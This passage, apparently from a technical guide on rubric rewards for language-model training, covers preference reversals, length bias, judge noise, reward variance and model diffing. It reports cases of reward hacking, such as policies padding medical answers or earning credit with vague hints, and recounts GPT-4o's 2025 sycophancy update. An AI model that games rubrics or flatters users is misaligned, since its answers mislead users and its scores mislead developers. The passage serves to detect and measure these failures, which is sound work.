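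The starting policy and the trained policy answer the same prompts, and judges compare each pair of answers twice. In one comparison they grade both answers against the rubric, and in the other they decide only which answer is better overall, without a rubric. If the same judges make both comparisons, any difference in verdict must come from their instructions or from chance.

| Preferred with the rubric | Preferred without it | Likely explanation |
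|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | The policy improved, or both comparisons miss the same fault |
| Trained | Starting | The rubric omits or underweights something that got worse |
| Starting | Trained | The policy improved in ways the rubric doesn't score |
| Starting | Starting | Training failed, or the policy exploited the training judge |

The second row is a preference reversal, the main sign of a coverage failure. A reversal does not prove one, because the rubric-free instructions may favour one kind of answer. A coverage failure can also occur without a reversal if other improvements outweigh it.

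In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong training judge, a three-judge panel's overall preference reversed when it judged without the rubric. The panel compared the trained and starting policies' answers to 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the starting policy on 78.4% without it. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. The judges preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the starting policy without it on 304 of these, and the opposite on 8.

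The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes when the policies answered HealthBench prompts instead:

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
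| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |

Each of the three judges preferred the starting policy on 68% to 73% of prompts. A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall score fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

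The choice of rubric-free judge can matter more than these figures suggest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare a trained Qwen3-4B with its starting version. The table shows how often each judge preferred the starting policy, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
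| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

According to both judges, training made the medical answers worse and the writing better. They gave opposite verdicts on the same science answers, so a developer with only one judge would have confidently drawn a conclusion that the other contradicts.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also uses two rubric-free judges, one from a different model family than the training judge. The two judges disagreed on about 12% of items in each of eight runs, which the paper interprets as evidence that they score independently. This steady disagreement shows that the judges differ, but they could still share errors on the items where they agree.

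### What the rubrics rewarded

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, while absence criteria penalise false or unwanted content.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met by starting policy | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
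| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Avoids certain content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Makes no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

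The gain on presence criteria added 13.4 points of reward (0.902 × 14.9), while the decline on absence criteria subtracted 0.2 points (0.086 × 2.0). Even if the trained policy had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, a third of what it gained on presence criteria. This rubric gave the policy a strong incentive to add content and little incentive to make sure the additions were true or useful.

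As the answers grew longer during training, they contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints and correlated the counts with the share of presence criteria met. They first subtracted each prompt's average from its values, because hard prompts have both more errors and fewer criteria met, which would hide any link between the two. After this adjustment, the share of criteria met correlated with the number of claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). Its correlation with answer length, measured on 500 prompts, was 0.53.

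This evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges. Subtracting the averages removes differences between prompts but not the shared upward trend over the run, and that trend alone can produce a correlation. Testing the explanation requires changing the rubric and training again.

Two studies changed the weights of the criteria, and neither found that this solved the problem. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same starting model on the same kind of medical prompts and reused Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions. The trained policy won 3.1% of comparisons against the starting policy with the standard reward, and 8.5% when a language model increased the weights of the absence criteria. On HealthBench prompts, it won 7.1% with the standard reward and 6.3% with the increased weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical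 criteria, gave no weight to formatting, and penalised needless medical tests. On criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used, the starting policy scored 54.1, while the trained policy scored 26.0 with the original weights and 25.3 with the new ones.

Changing how the judge combined the criteria helped more. When an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a related group, the score on the physicians' criteria rose to 34.9. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single grade, it rose to 36.7. The study concludes that adding up separate criteria is the main weakness, because a policy can make up for omitting critical advice with easy points elsewhere.

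The grouped version used the original criteria word for word and recovered about a third of the 28-point loss, so missing criteria cannot explain that third, though they may explain some of the rest. The single grade is harder to interpret because a judge that reads the whole answer may also respond to qualities the checklist omits.

### Whether the judges merely prefer shorter answers

One could object that the trained answers lost because they were long. This is plausible because the rubric-free instructions in Mahmoud and colleagues' study list conciseness among the qualities to score, and state that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

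The lower factual scores don't refute the objection, because the judges scored factual correctness by counting errors. An answer with one or two incorrect claims was supposed to score 5, and one with three or four, 3. Suppose the starting policy makes 20 claims and 1 is false. If training makes the answer 2.8 times as long at the same error rate, it will contain 56 claims, about 3 of them false. Its factual score will drop from 5 to 3 although its claims are as reliable as before. In the team's data, the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the share of presence criteria met (−0.01).

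Three false claims can still do a patient more harm than one, so this decline may matter even if the error rate per claim is unchanged. In that case, shorter answers would largely solve the problem, but they would not if the error rate has risen.

The HealthBench replication also fits the objection. Among 718 prompts without ties, the judges preferred the trained policy on 68% with the rubric and the starting policy on 57% without it, so the reversal was much weaker here. Mahmoud and colleagues relate this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so the rubrics can't explain why the rubric-free scores fell less. Answer length also increased less on these prompts, which could explain the smaller fall.

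Other results from strong training judges follow the same pattern:

| Study and prompts | Length relative to starting policy | Trained answer preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues, medicine | 3.8 times | 3.1% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | 2.8 times | At most 21.6% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench | 1.7 times | 43.3%, without ties |
| Ryu and colleagues, science | 1.7 times | 38.6% |
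| Mahmoud and colleagues, science | 1.6 times | 37.6% |

The two policies whose answers lengthened the most also lost most often. The judges may penalise length, or the added text may have made the answers worse. Truncation may also have contributed in the first row, where answers averaged 9,195 characters, close to what fits in that run's 2,000-token limit.

Some evidence also suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the response limit in training, which made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria barely changed, from 26.0 to 27.1. However, answers trained with the full limit were about four times as long as the starting policy's, so the shortened ones were still more than twice as long.

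The wording of the instructions may matter most. Ryu and colleagues trained policies on several alternative rewards, and one of these policies wrote answers 2.8 times as long as the starting policy's. It won 14.3% of comparisons with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 65.2% with instructions from another study. Ryu and colleagues did not test the policy trained on the standard reward with the second set of instructions, so it is unknown whether it would still do poorly with them. A developer should write the rubric-free instructions before seeing any results and repeat the comparison with at least one other version.

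### Length-matched and human comparisons

A length-matched comparison estimates which policy would win if both wrote equally long answers. Giving both the same length limit is not enough, because one may still write much less than the limit. With enough pairs of varying lengths, a developer can instead fit the formula

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log\frac{L_{\text{trained}}}{L_{\text{start}}}$$

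where P is the probability that a judge prefers the trained answer and L is an answer's length. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so a describes the preference that remains. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is −1.5. The trained policy then wins only 22% of comparisons when its answers are 2.8 times as long, but would win 57% at equal length. Its content would have improved, and the developer should work on length. If a is negative, the content has probably got worse too.

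This estimate is reliable only if some pairs are similar in length. If every trained answer is at least twice as long as the answer it is paired with, the result at equal length is an extrapolation. The ordinary comparison is still necessary because users receive the long answers, and padding that hides important advice is itself a fault.

Human comparisons can show whether the intended users share the judges' dislike of long answers. With 100 pairs, each on a different prompt, a preference of 78% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a small study can confirm or refute a large reversal. Patients can say which answer they find more useful, but medical experts have to check the facts. Human raters also have biases, which matter especially when users enjoy the unscored behaviour.

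### Searching for changes that nobody listed

A rubric-free comparison shows that something got worse, but it may not identify what. Its list of qualities can also omit the behaviour that matters. The developer therefore needs to search for differences between checkpoints without being limited to a preset list.

Counting features of the answers is an easy way to start. Software can count words, headings, bullet points, questions to the user, and hedges such as "may" or "in some cases". It can also compare the frequency of every word and short phrase at two checkpoints and list the largest changes, including ones nobody expected. To count false claims, a language model must separate the claims in each answer, and a strong judge or an expert must check them. The developer should report both the number of false claims per answer and their share of all claims, since only the number rises when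 answers merely get longer.

Ryu and colleagues use a related measure, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. This share fell from 46.6% to 25.5% during training with the standard reward. If average sentence length stayed about the same, the amount of correct and necessary text roughly doubled while other text grew about fivefold. The measure depends on the rubric, so useful content that the rubric omits counts as unnecessary.

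OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how useful a simple count can be. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched.

A later analysis found that responses with a "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent with the setting as without it. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the reward was encouraging the habit, this was not a coverage failure, and OpenAI removed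 that reward signal. Mentions had also become more common in responses without the setting, where the reward did not apply. A search limited to the conditions that a reward targets would miss such spillover.

Language models can also look for differences directly. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a procedure in four steps:

1. Two models answer the same prompts, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers.
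2. Software groups similar differences.
3. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B gives more warnings".
4. The direction of the hypothesis follows the majority of differences in the group.

The study used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that doesn't target any particular behaviour. It found this approach competitive with a more technical one, in which a third model reads both sets of answers and a sparse autoencoder breaks that model's internal activity into interpretable features. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how easily two models generate the words of a text, and finds narrow contexts in which one model does better, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. This method may detect small shifts in style, but a developer looking for false claims or missing advice has to read whole answers.

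A language model asked to find differences between two sets of answers will usually find some, because even answers from the same policy vary. To estimate roughly how many false alarms to expect, the developer can run the procedure on two sets of answers from the starting policy, where any hypotheses it produces are false alarms.

Each hypothesis then needs a test on fresh prompts. A judge should see one answer at a time, without knowing which policy wrote it, and decide whether it has the feature. Suppose that, out of 300 prompts, there are 25 where only the trained policy's answer has the feature and 5 where only the starting policy's answer does. If training had no effect, each of these 30 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

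The threshold should depend on how many hypotheses the developer tests. With 40 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, about two would pass by chance. Dividing 5% by 40 gives a stricter threshold of 0.125%. The split of 25 to 5 passes this stricter threshold, but a split of 21 to 9 would pass only the 5% threshold.

If a dangerous behaviour is absent from 300 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer who suspects such a behaviour should therefore write prompts that are likely to provoke it.

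After confirming a change, the developer can edit the feature into or out of some answers and regrade them, as in the audit before training. If the reward stays the same, the change is unscored. An unscored change can be harmful or an improvement, so the developer has to judge that separately.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI shows why these searches should not rely on user preferences alone. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

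According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and reports no measurements of each change's effect. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

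The update went through several checks before its release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Lacked the right signals to show sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |
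| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process | |

The reward partly covered sycophancy, because the primary signal had restrained it. The new mix gave that signal too little weight and added an incentive towards sycophancy. The coverage gap was in the release tests, none of which measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems.

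The user trial was a form of rubric-free comparison, and its result was misleading. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A policy that learned to please users in the moment would have done well on both. Agreement between the reward and the trial was therefore weak evidence of quality, just as agreement between a training judge and a reference judge is weak evidence when they share an error.

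A targeted test could have measured sycophancy more directly. For example, a developer can ask the same question twice, changing only the user's stated opinion, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. The developer could then compare this rate before and after the update, and the result would not depend on whether users enjoy agreement. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

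## Measuring whether the reward still separates better answers from worse

A reward can cover every behaviour that matters and still stop teaching the policy anything. Its informativeness, as defined earlier, is the correlation between reward and quality within a prompt. To measure it in parts, write the reward as R = M + ε, where M is the average grade the judge would give an answer over many gradings and ε is the error in a single grading. If ε is unrelated to quality, then

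$$\operatorname{Corr}(R, Q) = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{\operatorname{Var}(M) + \operatorname{Var}(\epsilon)}}\;\cdot\;\operatorname{Corr}(M, Q)$$

A developer therefore has to check whether the reward varies within the group at all, how much of that variation a second grading would reproduce (the square root), and whether the reproducible part increases with quality (the last factor).

### Equal rewards and saturated criteria

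When every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantage would be 0/0. Standard implementations either set it to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes, or add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes it 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens.

A single criterion can stop separating answers while the rest of the rubric still does. In the original ibuprofen group, all four answers advised asking a pharmacist or doctor, so criterion C was saturated. It added 2/8 = 0.25 to every reward and to the mean. Without that credit, the rewards fall from 0.625, 0.875, 0.25 and 1.0 to 0.375, 0.625, 0 and 0.75, but the advantages are still −0.22, 0.65, −1.53 and 1.09.

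*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces saturated criteria but not those that every answer fails, since the policy may still learn to meet them.

### Four measures of variation

For a group of G answers, these measures need only the rewards and verdicts that training already produces:

- The zero-variance share is the fraction of groups in which all rewards are equal.
- The tie rate is the fraction of the G(G − 1)/2 pairs in a group whose rewards differ by less than a small tolerance.
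- The high-and-flat share is the fraction of groups with a high mean reward and a standard deviation below a threshold.
- The saturated share is the fraction of the rubric's weight that belongs to saturated criteria, averaged over groups.

The table applies them to four invented groups graded with the ibuprofen rubric. The tolerance is 0.01, and a group is "high and flat" if its mean is at least 0.8 and its standard deviation is at most 0.06.

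| Rewards | Standard deviation | Tie rate | High and flat | Saturated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 100% | Yes | 100% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.875 | 0.054 | 50% | Yes | 87.5% |
| 0.625, 0.875, 0.25, 1 | 0.286 | 0% | No | 25% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (C only) | 0 | 100% | No | 25% |

Rewards in the first and last groups both have zero variance, but the policy satisfied the judge in one group and mostly failed in the other. Rewards in the second group are high and nearly equal, but the policy can still learn from that group because one answer left out the maximum dose.

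These numbers depend on the group size. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of full marks and otherwise earns 0, all rewards are equal in 66% of groups of four, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 16. A developer who changes the group size during a run therefore can't compare the figures before and after. Tian and colleagues measured the effect on single criteria by drawing smaller samples from groups of eight. With four answers, a criterion looked saturated in 13.2% of cases even though the full group contained a lower score. With six, this happened in 4.73% of cases. Even if all eight answers meet a criterion, the policy's true failure rate on it could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

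A reward can also be too coarse to separate better answers from worse. Jin and colleagues trained a model to build web applications with a reward of 1 if an application met every functional requirement and 0 otherwise, so an application with one small fault scored the same as one that didn't run. The model's pass rate rose only from 26.85% to 27.00%. With a graded reward that distinguished invalid code, crashes and degrees of success, it reached 33.00%.

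### Why near-equal rewards slow learning

Ties are the extreme case of low reward variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance slows learning even when the reward ranks every answer correctly. For a prompt x, the variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))^2\big]$$

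Let V be this variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time T that training needs to raise the average score by a given amount satisfies

$$T \;\ge\; c\, V^{-1/3}$$

If V is eight times smaller, the minimum time doubles. The bound holds for both the training reward and true quality. Policy-gradient training raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is from the average, so near-equal rewards produce small updates. The proof also shows that the updates can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

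The theorem assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The constant c depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for drift, the maximum answer length and the model's architecture. The theorem gives a lower bound on training time, so high variance removes one obstacle to fast learning but does not guarantee it.

The proof is also limited to training on the plain reward, whereas GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. Shrinking all reward differences by a factor of ten would reduce V by a factor of 100 but leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. The team nevertheless reports that its conclusions hold in experiments with GRPO.

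A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward makes learning arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate reward leads to faster learning by scoring one good answer far above all others. This is possible because accuracy measures how many pairs of answers a reward ranks correctly, not how far apart their scores are. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer.

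In the main experiment, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, Pythia, on that reward and on several substitutes, all normalised to the same scale. The algorithm, RLOO, compares answers within a group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Four of the rewards were:

| Training reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
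|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one substitute reward worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a reward built to be accurate but have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy correlated with the gain more strongly than either alone, at 0.94. With longer training, the gains in true quality from substitute rewards levelled off sooner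 than those from the true reward and could reverse.

According to a third theorem, the best reward depends on the starting policy, because a reward that separates one policy's answers may barely separate another's. For the same reason, a criterion with a large strong–weak edge before training can become saturated on the answers the policy writes later.

### When a long run goes flat

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, followed the zero-variance share through a run of 1,000 steps. One model, Qwen3-8B, alternated between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for them, in phases of fixed length. The team tested it on the same 100 prompts each time:

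| Step | Groups with zero variance | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

More rubrics were well formed at step 1,000 than at step 200, but more groups were flat, so better-formed rubrics did not guarantee a more informative reward. The late jump from 29% to 44% is limited evidence because it appears only at the last measurement of one run. With 100 prompts, it is a little over two standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent.

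Chen and colleagues built a method called RACE around the question of why a group is flat. The rubric may fail to register differences between the answers, or the policy may be writing nearly the same answer each time. RACE sorts groups in two steps:

1. It flags a group if its standard deviation is at most 0.03 or its tie rate is at least 70%. These are starting values that RACE adjusts during training.
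2. It measures how varied the flagged answers are, by the share of three-word sequences that are distinct and by the average distance between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). If both are low, the group is "diversity-collapsed". Otherwise it is "rubric-failed".

RACE leaves both kinds of group out of the policy's update and uses the rubric-failed ones to train its rubric writer.

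The listed threshold for distinct sequences, 0.05, seems too low. Eight identical answers with no internal repetition contain each sequence eight times, so their distinct share is 1/8, or 0.125. Because this is above the threshold, RACE would classify the copies' equal scores as a rubric failure. This calculation assumes that the sequences consist of words, which the paper doesn't specify, and the figure would differ for sequences of letters. A developer should set the threshold by running the measure on groups of answers that people have judged to be near-copies.

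The label "rubric-failed" is also only a hypothesis. Four answers can recommend a pharmacist in four different ways and be equally good, so a tie can be the right result. To check, the developer can show pairs of answers from the flagged groups to a reference panel that doesn't see the rubric. If the panel consistently prefers the same answer in both orders of presentation, the reward has missed a difference. If the panel has no stable preference, the answers are probably equally good, though the panel may be missing the same difference as the reward.

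Tied scores often hide differences. In 3,336 cases where all eight of a policy's video scripts had full marks on some criteria, Tian and colleagues had a model replace up to three of those criteria with checks for flaws it found in the scripts. The new criteria gave the eight scripts different scores in 78.2% of cases. Some of those differences may be judge noise, because any new criterion gives the judge another chance to be inconsistent.

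Chen and colleagues also examined 32,653 groups from RACE's own training. All rewards were equal in 24.5% of the groups, and in 95.5% of these flat groups every answer scored at least 0.8. High scores were common overall, with every answer at 0.8 or above in 75.4% of all groups. Even so, these percentages imply that high-scoring groups were flat more often than the rest, at about 31% compared with 4.5%.

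The team concludes that the answers had met all the criteria, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, is a small model that gave each answer one overall grade, so there are no verdicts on separate criteria to help distinguish the two explanations. The same data also show that the zero-variance share isn't enough on its own. It fell from 24.2% early in training to 22.4% at the end, which looks like a slight improvement, but the average standard deviation also fell, from 0.073 to 0.064.

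### When the variation is noise

In GRPO, a group with rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 has a mean of 0.8025 and a standard deviation of 0.00433, so the last answer's advantage is 0.0075/0.00433, or about 1.73, and the others get −0.58. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 produce the same advantages. As *SCOPE* (2026) notes, the squared advantages in a group add up to the number of answers unless all the rewards are equal. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to a difference of one hundredth as to the difference between a useless answer and a perfect one.

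This makes advantages a poor metric to monitor. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) tracks the share of advantages between −0.1 and 0.1, which grew during training as more groups approached a mean reward of 1. This measure detects exact ties but would miss the problem in the group above, which is visible in the standard deviation of the group's rewards before the division.

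A score difference of 0.01 might still be real, but if the judge would reverse it on a second grading, GRPO has trained on noise as strongly as it would on a real difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect this to get worse as the policy improves, because its answers become more alike and the judge scores them within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In *ArenaRL*, their study of agents that plan trips and write research reports, they repeatedly graded the same answers to one example prompt and found that the judge's noise was about as large as the spread between answers.

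Repeated grading lets a developer separate the two. Suppose a judge grades four answers three times each, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Answer | Three gradings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 84, 82 | 82 |
| 2 | 86, 82, 84 | 84 |
| 3 | 82, 86, 84 | 84 |
| 4 | 88, 84, 86 | 86 |

The first gradings put answer 2 second, and the second gradings put it last. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the variance of each answer's three grades (dividing by 2, one less than the number of grades) and average the results. This is the noise variance, here 4.
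2. Compute the variance of the four averages, dividing by 3. This gives 2.67, but the averages still contain a third of the noise variance, 1.33.
3. Subtract that remainder. The variance due to the answers is 2.67 − 1.33 = 1.33.

The reliability of a single grade is the answers' share of the total variance, 1.33/(1.33 + 4) = 25%. Its square root is the first factor in the formula for informativeness, so a single grade's correlation with quality can't exceed 0.5 here, even if the judge's average grades follow quality perfectly. One group of four gives a very rough estimate, and the subtraction can produce a negative number, so a developer should average both variances over about a hundred groups before dividing.

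*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) asks how often such noise flips the direction of training. For an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation above its group's mean, and with independent, normally distributed errors, the chance of a positive advantage is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and each σ is the square root of a variance from the calculation above. With a reliability of 25% and four answers, the chance is 75%. Training would discourage a clearly better answer one time in four. At a reliability of 50% the chance rises to 88%.

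Averaging m gradings raises the reliability from ρ to mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Three gradings would raise a reliability of 25% to 50%, and nine would raise it to 75%. Another option is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. *Dr. GRPO* would give the 0.81 answer an advantage of 0.0075, compared with 0.3125 for the best answer in the original ibuprofen group, so the noisy group would hardly affect the policy. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) supports this with agents trained on an additional reward for predicting what happens next. Training collapsed when the spread of that extra reward dominated the group, and the study attributes the danger to the division rather than to comparing answers within a group. Without the division, though, the policy also learns slowly from small but real differences, as Razin and colleagues' theorem predicts.

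With randomness switched off, a judge may give an answer the same grade every time and look reliable, even though a trivial change to the prompt would change the grade. When repeating the grading, the developer should therefore vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the criteria or the layout of the answer. If the judge uses a rubric, it also helps to record which criteria get different verdicts between runs, since those probably need clearer wording.

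Regrading doesn't expose an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge favours long answers on every grading, the calculation will count that preference as a difference between the answers.

### Whether the variation follows quality

The most direct check is to have the reference panel grade whole rollout groups and compare the two rankings. For each group, count the pairs of answers that the training reward and the reference score put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs:

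$$\tau = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{opposite order}}{G(G-1)/2}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and ties count as zero. Averaging this value over prompts tests the reward the way GRPO uses it.

Reward hacking can leave every measure of variation untouched while this one collapses. Suppose that, in the original ibuprofen group, the reference agreed with the training judge on every criterion. Later in training, the policy has learned to earn credit with vague hints, and a new group happens to receive the same four rewards:

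| Answer | Training reward | Reference score, early group | Reference score, later group | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 (meets A, C) | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 (meets B, C) | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 (meets C) | −1.53 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.125 (meets D) | 1.09 |

Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.286, no ties and the same advantages. If the judge credits the hints every time, reliability is also perfect. But τ falls from 1 to −0.33 because only two of the six pairs are still in the right order. In the later group, the worst answer gets the largest advantage.

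Razin and colleagues saw the same dissociation in practice when they compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance with every starting policy and the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to true quality.

For a yes-or-no reward, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows when training favours bad answers over good ones. Let a be the share of bad answers that the judge wrongly accepts and b the share of good answers it wrongly rejects. The average advantage of good answers minus that of bad ones is (1 − a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, so training favours bad answers on average when a + b is greater than 1. If the judge accepts 60% of vague hints but only 50% of answers that name a real alternative, then 1 − a − b is −0.1. The rewards still vary a great deal, but on average training moves the policy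 towards the hints.

If all the answers are equally good, τ will be near zero even for a perfect judge, so a low τ doesn't always mean that the reward is at fault. The developer should therefore also report the share of pairs that the panel clearly separates, such as those where all members prefer the same answer, and the training reward's accuracy on those pairs. If that share is small, the answers have probably become similar in quality.

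A panel of three judging four answers to each of 100 prompts must give 1,200 verdicts on whole answers. If reward and reference were unrelated, τ for a single group of four would have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. That is small enough to detect a fall in the average from 0.6 to 0.4. The panel should also compare the answers in some groups without the rubric, to cover behaviours the rubric omits.

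### Accuracy among the best answers

Averaging over all pairs gives a mistake about two poor answers the same weight as a mistake about two excellent ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the second mistake does far more damage. Their analysis starts from the policy that best trades reward against drift from the starting policy π₀. This ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential factor:

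$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the drift penalty. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy, and that the reward only rearranges those values. The drift is then the same for every rearrangement, but the average quality depends heavily on where the errors are.

With β = 0.1, their formula gives these results:

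| Reward | Pairs in the right order | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 100% | 0.90 |
| Reversed among the worse half of answers | 75% | 0.90 |
| Reversed among the better half | 75% | 0.60 |

The starting policy averages 0.50. The two faulty rewards have the same accuracy and variance, yet training on one loses almost none of the gain, while training on the other loses three quarters of it. This happens because more than 99% of the trained policy's answers come from the half with the higher rewards. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues find that ranking only the top 10% of answers correctly is nearly enough once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

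Unlike this model, GRPO takes many small steps in real training, and answers that are among the best now may be average later. As the policy improves, the errors that matter most will therefore shift to higher-quality answers. The model also leaves out ties, which rubrics are prone to. Zhang and colleagues point out that excellent and very good answers can easily earn the same rubric score.

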